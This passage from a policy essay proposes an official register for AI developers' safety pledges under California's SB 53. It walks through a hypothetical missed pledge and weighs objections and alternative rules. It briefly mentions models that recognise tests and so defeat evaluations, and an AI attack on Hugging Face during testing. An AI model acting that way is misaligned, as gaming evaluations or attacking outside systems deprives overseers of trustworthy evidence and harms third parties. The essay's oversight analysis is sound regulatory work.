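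An official register would also preserve the original wording. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with a changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the framework it wrote to comply with California law, so readers cannot check its list of changes against them.

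Suppose a large developer in California wants to register a pledge to publish its safety test results. It might fill in the form like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Act | Publish the full results of its tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, including the number of attempts and the score on each test |
| Date | The day on which the public can first use a new flagship model, even if the company calls the release experimental |
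| Evidence | A link to the results, and a signed statement by a named executive that they are complete |
| Permitted gaps | Details that would help an attacker, if the company describes what it has removed and why |
| Changes | 30 days' notice, except where publication would create an immediate danger |
| Current practice | The company publishes summaries only |
| Legal status | The pledge is also part of the company's safety framework under SB 53 |

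The pledge goes further than SB 53, which requires only summaries of the results (California *Business and Professions Code*, section 22757.12). The entry on current practice lets readers see whether the pledge changes anything, which Wang and colleagues could not establish for the White House commitments.

The last field matters if the case is referred, because California's attorney general would not have to show that breaking a pledge in the framework misled anyone.

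### A missed pledge, step by step

The developer registers its pledge on 1 March 2027. On 1 June it releases a new flagship model and publishes only the summary that SB 53 requires, not the full results. The next morning the office marks the pledge "overdue".

On 3 June the office sends the developer a question letter to ask where the results are, when the tests ended and who approved the release. The developer has five working days to reply.

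| The developer's possible answer | What the office would check | The office's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The published summary is enough | The wording of the pledge | Reject the answer, or accept that the wording was unclear and ask for a better version |
| The tests are not finished | The test logs and the published summary | Agree a new date, or refer the case at once if the summary claimed that the tests were complete |
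| The results would help attackers | The full results, with help from a technical expert who keeps them confidential | Accept narrow redactions, or insist that the developer publish more |
| Someone forgot to publish them | Whether the results are now public | Close the case as "kept late", or investigate if this keeps happening |

Suppose the developer replies on 10 June that its outside testers need more time to check the results. The office could accept this and set a new date. But the developer does not explain why it released the model before the testers had finished, so the office calls the head of safety testing and the executive who approved the release to an interview on 17 June. It asks them to bring the test logs, the correspondence with the testers and the record of the release decision.

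The records show that the testers finished on 24 May. A manager then held the results back because the new model had scored worse than the old one on a test of its safeguards.

The office orders the developer to explain publicly by 1 July why it withheld the results, and to publish them by 15 July. If the developer meets both dates, it will avoid a warning. The office could instead offer to keep the matter private if the developer publishes the results within days. That might be the fastest way to get them, but customers would not learn why they had been withheld.

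In the United States, the developer might argue that the order violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The office could reduce this risk by publishing the developer's written answers itself.

The false reply of 10 June may also be easier to punish than the missed deadline, because SB 53's ban on false statements covers what a developer says about following its framework.

The developer publishes its explanation on time but does not publish the results by 15 July. On 16 July the office sends it a draft warning and gives it ten working days to respond. On 2 August the office publishes the warning alongside the developer's reply. The warning quotes the pledge, describes what the records show and sets a final deadline of 31 August.

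If the results are still missing on 1 September, the office must send its file to the attorney general. The office cannot make him sue, but the statute could require him to announce within 60 days whether he will. Otherwise the developer might expect the case to be dropped without public notice.

The process takes 92 days from the release to the referral. If the developer publishes the results at any point, the office closes the case and records how many days late they were. Even then, the office could still refer the false reply, because publishing the results does not make the reply true.

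### If the developer changes its pledge first

Now suppose the developer decides in April that it wants to have 30 days after each release to publish its results. It files a notice on 26 April, and the change takes effect on 26 May, six days before the release. The results are then due on 1 July.

The office compares the old and new wording of the pledge, asks for the reason for the change and checks whether the company is about to release a model. The developer might say that its outside testers need more time, or that its rivals publish nothing. The office can return an incomplete notice, but it cannot reject a change because it dislikes the reason. It publishes both versions and labels the change "weakened". Customers and employees then have a month to object before the new terms apply.

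If the developer waits until 10 May to file its notice, the change takes effect on 9 June, so the old pledge still covers the release on 1 June. The developer must publish its results on 1 June, postpone the release or break the pledge. The notice period therefore prevents a company from dropping a pledge just before a release, but a company that plans ahead can still file its notice in time.

A regulator with the power to veto changes could stop developers from withdrawing their pledges. The Takeover Panel has this power over bidders' undertakings, but few bidders give them, and AI developers would probably also be reluctant to register a pledge they could not withdraw. A veto would be fairer if the developer had received something in return for its pledge, such as a government contract.

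Developers would also have to describe their changes better than they do now. Zhu examined eight revisions of safety frameworks for which the developer had published some explanation. The explanations did not identify 252 (64%) of the 392 material changes. For 134 of these, they mentioned the commitment or its general type but not what had changed or in which direction. They did not mention the other 118 at all.

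Zhu found that about three-quarters of changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies' explanations did not identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind deleted the figure of a doubling in the pace of progress from its threshold for models that speed up AI research, and its announcement said it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

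When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, it explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but it did not identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes.

These figures are approximate. AI models made by Anthropic did much of the initial classification and all of the repeat checks, and Zhu, who had designed the categories, settled the disagreements. No other person classified the changes independently. The models often gave different answers on whether an explanation was clear enough, but the overall pattern held when different models repeated part of the work.

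SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already require developers to explain their revisions, but a general explanation can satisfy both. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the text would help readers check the list. When Zhu traced one of Anthropic's marked-up revisions in full, the markings showed all five material changes, while the written accounts published with it omitted two.

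### Would companies promise less?

A company can avoid the process by registering nothing, or by registering only what it already planned to do. The developers that take safety most seriously might also face the most official questions.

The best reply is to make it easy to tell registered promises from unregistered ones. The statute could require developers to state beside any unregistered safety promise that no official will check it. A company could still say that it "takes safety seriously", but customers would know that this meant little. Large customers could also insist on registered pledges, as governments have sometimes done when a company needed their support.

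Zhu's figures show that developers are already weakening their promises without such a scheme, so they might not maintain their current pledges even if officials left them alone. The objection is still strong, because the scheme would probably produce fewer pledges and would be worthwhile only if companies kept more of those that remained.

### What if the developer has no share price?

Much of the evidence on public criticism comes from share prices, which unlisted companies do not have. Among the leading American developers, this limitation now matters mainly for OpenAI.

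Unlisted companies still need investors, customers and staff, and a warning can affect all of them. The employers who improved their workplaces after OSHA's press releases did so for reasons other than a fall in their own share prices, probably including pressure from workers.

The office could also name the executive who signed the pledge. The Shanghai Stock Exchange can temporarily refuse to accept a company's listing application. An American office would lack that power, but the scheme could require a developer that plans to list to describe any warnings in its prospectus, so that investors would see them before buying shares.

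The reply is weaker for a company with plenty of private funding and no plans to go public, so the scheme would have to rely mostly on the threat of referral.

### Can the office check claims about secret systems?

Officials could easily check whether a company had published its test results, but checking whether the results were complete or the tests were any good would be much harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow their safety frameworks, and notes the scarcity of public information and the lack of standardised external audits.

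More disclosure would solve only part of this problem. According to Rost, it can make sentencing software easier to oversee, because people with ordinary statistical training can understand it. Disclosure helps much less with a model that can recognise a test. Rost also compares AI with nuclear inspections, in which officials can count centrifuges. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one.

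The office should register pledges to do things that people can verify, and should not certify that a model is safe. It could accept a pledge to run a named test, let an outside evaluator watch, and publish the score by a certain date. It should reject a pledge that "our models will be safe", because no evidence would settle whether the company had kept it.

To check acts inside the company, the office would rely on signed statements, embedded evaluators and employees who report problems. These employees may not have enough protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group its whistleblower protections cover. The scheme would need broader protection for anyone who tells the office that a signed statement is false.

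Even then, readers of the register might mistake a kept pledge for evidence that the model was safe.

### What if the warning comes too late?

In the example, the office publishes its warning 62 days after the release. If someone had used the model to start an epidemic in the first week, the warning would have come too late to prevent it. The formal response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took even longer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the attorney general's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

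A pledge about release day could not have prevented that attack, which happened during testing. A better pledge would set deadlines that fall before the dangerous activity begins. For example, a developer could promise to send the office an outside expert's report on its testing environment ten days before starting a high-risk test. If the report did not arrive, the office could ask questions while there was still time to postpone the test.

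California already collects some information about models before their release. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The registry office could compare these summaries with the developer's pledges.

In an emergency, the office could also skip steps and refer a case on the first day. But it could not stop the test or release, and a later fine would not undo the harm. This is the scheme's most serious weakness. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) also questions whether SB 53, which centres on disclosure, can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. Disclosure-based regulation probably cannot deal adequately with irreversible harm unless the regulator has the power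 to stop the developer first.

### Could officials use the scheme against their opponents?

An official could question one company about every small delay and ignore the failures of another that supports the government. Even if every warning were accurate, readers would get a false picture of which companies keep their promises.

Political influence over AI enforcement is a realistic concern in the United States. The FTC proposed its policy on slanted AI answers under an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a civil liberties group, and its co-signatories asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They support action against genuine deception but oppose government efforts to dictate what private speakers may say.

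The best protection is to leave the office little choice about when to act. It would send a question letter after every missed date, give every company the same time to reply, and publish its reasons whenever it closed a case. Researchers could then compare how it treated different developers. The statute could also limit the register to pledges on matters such as testing, security and incident reports, and exclude pledges about a model's political opinions.

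Officials would still decide which excuses to accept, and a hostile official could find fault with every answer. Giving the director a fixed term and companies a right of appeal would help, as would the other safeguards that any published warning needs. But a government could still pressure the attorney general after a referral, or pressure the office through its budget.

### Two alternatives

The law could require developers to follow their own published policies, as SB 53 does, instead of starting with questions and warnings. Or it could set fixed safety rules that apply whatever a company has promised.

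| | Disclosure-based scheme | Duty to follow one's own policy | Fixed safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the developer must do? | The developer | The developer, on subjects the law lists | The legislature or a regulator |
| Can the developer weaken the requirement? | Yes, after giving notice | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | No |
| What can follow a first breach? | Questions, publicity and then a referral | A lawsuit for a fine | A fine, or an order to stop if the law allows one |
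| What could it miss? | Dangers that no company has made a pledge about | Promises outside the policy, and weak policies | Dangers that the rules did not foresee |

More US states are requiring AI developers to follow their own safety policies. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has joined California and New York in passing laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. In the example, California's attorney general could sue the developer on 2 June without any letter or interview, because the pledge was part of the developer's safety framework.

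That threat is stronger than a warning, but someone still has to notice the missing results and find out why the company withheld them. The registry office would do this for every deadline and could settle most small failures without a lawsuit. The two approaches would therefore work better together. The office would collect evidence, and the attorney general would act on the worst cases.

Neither would help much if the developer's policy was weak. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as security and the use of outside assessors, but mostly lets the developer decide what to do about each. An analysis by the California Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach" and describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not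 cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The state sued over the attack under a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices.

The legislature recognised that transparency would not be enough, writing in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety would also depend partly on developers taking due care.

Fixed rules would bind every developer they covered, including those that had made no pledges, and could require action before a dangerous test begins. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, even OpenAI has now asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

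Safety rules are difficult to write because officials have to know what to require. A rule written in 2025 to stop chatbots from giving dangerous instructions might not have covered hundreds of AI agents working together to attack another company. A rule that requires a particular test could also become useless once models learned to recognise it. Developers can update their own policies faster, but they can also weaken them.

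Some proposals combine disclosure with standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023) argued for a process to set standards for developers, along with registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are doing. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* would keep the published frameworks but have a federal regulator set minimum standards for them. The scheme would apply only to a handful of well-funded developers and expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. States could still demand more than the federal minimum.

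A minimum standard of this kind would address the strongest objections to the disclosure-based scheme, because a developer could not escape it by promising less, and a regulator could enforce it before a release. The register would then be most useful for promises that go beyond the minimum, such as publishing full test results instead of a summary. If a developer breaks one of those promises, a few months' delay while the regulator sends letters and warnings may be acceptable, because the scheme lets companies try safety measures that no law yet requires.
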